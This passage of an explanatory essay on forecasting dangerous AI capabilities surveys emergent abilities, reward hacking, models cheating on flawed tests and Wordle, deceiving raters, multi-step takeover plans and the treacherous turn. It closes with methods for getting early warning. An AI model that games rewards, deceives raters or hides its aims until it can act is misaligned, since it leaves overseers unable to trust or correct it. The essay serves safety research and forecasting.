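A danger can also appear without any change to the model's weights. In the three-proposal game, o3 usually failed to persuade the rational bot unless the researchers gave it the bot's information and preferences. An assistant that stores past conversations may already have much of that information about its user, which could make up for the model's failure to ask questions.

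Longer conversations could have a similar effect. Steinhardt pointed out that in a short exchange a model can use only tactics that work on the average person, but in a long one it can learn about an individual's beliefs, fears and wishes. Tools let a model take new kinds of action, and software can let it check its work and try again, which is how the 20-step plan succeeded.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes an experiment in which models played ten games of Wordle in a row, remembering the earlier games, and could cheat by finding the hidden solution. Three models played 20 such series each. They often needed several games to discover the cheat, but after using it once they almost always used it again. Two other models never cheated in this set-up.

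Suppose a model has a 10% chance of discovering a cheat in any game. If it forgets everything between games, it cheats in 10% of them, but if it remembers and always repeats a successful cheat, its chance of cheating in the tenth game is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Resetting an oracle after every question, as some early writers proposed, would prevent this increase.

New instructions alone can suddenly improve what a model can do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models became sharply better at adding large numbers when prompted to work step by step. But a new technique helps only if the model is already capable enough to use it. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that asking for step-by-step reasoning on mathematical word problems beat ordinary prompting only in models with roughly 100 billion weights or more.

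This route can also be the fastest. Training a new model takes months, but a company can switch on a new feature for hundreds of millions of people within days.

### Do abilities themselves jump?

So far, the underlying abilities have grown smoothly or not at all. Researchers disagree about whether abilities also jump.

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They collected dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion weights scored close to zero, and performance rose sharply at 13 billion. Google's LaMDA models showed a similar jump at 68 billion.

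A larger model may succeed where a smaller one failed, so it is risky to explain failures too quickly. The largest GPT-3 model, for example, did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later managed the task with 540 billion weights and no major change of design.

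*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued in reply that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability p, and a five-digit answer counts only if every digit is correct. The score is then about p⁵, so as p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score goes from 3% to 33% to 77%. A short test can also make small models seem worse than they are. A model that answers 1% of questions correctly has a 61% chance of scoring zero on a test of 50.

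Schaeffer and colleagues used GPT-3 models to test whether apparent jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict score but asked many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, both of which give no partial credit. They concluded that some of the reported emergent abilities were illusions, but not that models can never have them.

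Wei and colleagues had already noticed part of this. On six tasks, small models assigned more probability to the right answers as they grew, even while their scores stayed near chance. But the researchers considered the choice of score an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tasks, which don't require a long answer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that the choice of score doesn't explain the results on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation between French and English. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites work by Du and colleagues, who compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On certain tasks, an ability appeared only once prediction errors fell below a particular level, even under scores that give partial credit.

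The clearest recent evidence of real jumps comes from Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They examined copies of small language models saved throughout training, with ten training runs at each of five model sizes. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability it gave to the right answer stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. The jump came at an apparently random time in each run, though earlier on average in larger models.

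The researchers also found the cause of the jump, which coincided with the model learning where to look in the preceding text. When they transferred the attention patterns from the copy just after the jump to the copy just before it, the earlier copy gained most of the missing ability.

These results are compatible with smooth averages, because if ten runs jump at ten different times, their average rises in ten small steps. But a company usually trains only one very large model and has to deal with whatever happens in that run. The main limitation is that the largest model in the study had only 410 million weights. The tasks were also far simpler than persuading someone.

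The argument that emergence is a mirage offers limited reassurance about oracles. Schaeffer's formula for the chance of getting every digit of a five-digit answer right also applies to completing every step of a 20-step plan. Researchers can choose whether to give credit for four correct digits, but a takeover plan that fails at the nineteenth step may achieve nothing. Smooth progress on the individual steps would then give better warning, but the harm could still arrive abruptly.

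### Sharp and smooth growth in reward exploitation

The evidence on how models exploit flawed rewards is also divided. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulations: road traffic, a pandemic, diabetes treatment and a video game. They wrote nine flawed rewards, which resembled the real objective but differed from it. With five of them, more capable agents did worse at the real objective, and with four of those five the decline was sudden.

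In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The goal was to shorten people's journeys, but the reward measured average speed. Smaller networks let the cars join, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped the cars on the slip road. Traffic on the motorway no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose while the people in the stopped cars were stuck. Anyone watching only the reward would have seen an improvement. Pan and colleagues concluded that extending visible trends isn't enough to catch every case like this.

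Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found smooth curves in language models. A large reward model played the part of human judgement, and smaller reward models learned to imitate it. The researchers then selected answers that the imitations liked and checked what the large one thought of them. When the model wrote n answers and the imitation picked its favourite, the true score followed

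R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far selection has moved the answers away from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the imitation. The true score rises until d = α/2β and then falls, while the imitation's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after looking at values of n up to 1,000, and it still held when they went up to 60,000.

They expected a larger language model to exploit the imitation faster, but it didn't. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights reached their best true score at almost the same d, and the gap between the two scores was nearly the same.

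The two studies don't really contradict each other. Pan's agents had to choose between distinct strategies, since a car either joins the motorway or doesn't. Gao's models could make their answers more pleasing in many small ways, and the researchers averaged over many questions, which smooths the curve for the reason Steinhardt gave. Gao and colleagues also compared only two sizes of language model, and mostly varied the reward model and the amount of selection. Flattery seems more like Gao's case because it comes in degrees, while inventing a fault to get a bigger computer is more like Pan's.

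Even the smooth curves don't cover every variable. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the result depends on the amount of human preference data. A developer would want to know this before deciding how much data to collect.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) used flawed automatic tests to train models to write programs. By the end of training, a model with 1.5 billion weights was cheating in 8% of its attempts, one with 7 billion in 48% and one with 14 billion in 65%. They call this pattern threshold-like, though with so few sizes it could also be a steep but continuous rise.

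But *SpecBench* (2026) reports the opposite trend in long programming tasks. Nearly all models passed the tests they could see, but stronger models did better on hidden tests of whether the program worked, so the gap between their visible and hidden test results was smaller, though never zero. *EvilGenie* (2025) also found that cheating fell with ability among Anthropic's reasoning models, but could not rule out that it had merely moved to harder tasks.

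That possibility fits Wu and Tang's results well. A stronger model has less need to cheat on a problem it can solve honestly, so low cheating rates on today's tests may be weak evidence of how it would behave on problems it can't solve. For an oracle, those would often be the problems where people are least able to check the answers.

### What would give warning

To anticipate a payoff switch, developers need to know how often deception would succeed if the model tried it, as well as how often it happens. A model that never deceives its raters could have a 50% chance of success or a 90% chance. Researchers can estimate this rate by instructing a model to deceive raters on many kinds of question. They can also look for signs that a model understands a flaw before exploiting it. Beigi and colleagues regularly showed their model faulty programs that the flawed tests would accept, and asked whether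 each program was correct, whether the tests would pass it, and why. The share of programs for which the model understood the whole problem rose above 35% about 40 training steps before cheating became frequent.

In the same study, switching to an accurate reward cut cheating from 40% to 3% but hardly changed the model's understanding of the flaws. When the researchers brought the flawed reward back, frequent cheating returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Good behaviour after a correction is therefore weak evidence that the danger has gone.

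When a plan has many steps, measuring performance on the steps gives the best warning. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this when small models score near zero. Researchers give each model part of a correct solution and see how much help it needs. Performance rises smoothly with the amount of help, and larger models need less, so the researchers can estimate how a much larger model will do with none. Across several families of models and tests, the median forecasting error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for the usual method. A safety team could give a model the first 15 steps of a simulated influence campaign and see whether it can finish. But the team would have to write a plan that works, and a model might succeed with a plan nobody had thought of.

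Even a genuine jump may be predictable if researchers know what comes before it. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small models with identical settings and recorded when each formed a simple component needed to continue a repeated pattern. That timing predicted almost perfectly which models would gain the ability early and which late, typically about 15% of training in advance. Nobody has identified a comparable precursor for manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published before these two forecasting studies, says researchers can't yet tell whether new methods will make emergence more predictable.

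The treacherous turn gives the least warning, because the system is trying not to give any. Developers can still test for the abilities it requires, and examine a model's internal activity for signs that it is behaving well only temporarily. Clumsy early attempts would be the clearest warning, provided people treated them as one and didn't just train the model until the attempts stopped, since that training might remove the aim behind them or might teach the system to wait.

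A change in use should be the easiest of these to prepare for, since the developer decides when it happens. A company can test a model with the memory, tools and long conversations it plans to offer, then release each feature to a small group first. It loses that control if it publishes the weights, because anyone can then add those features.
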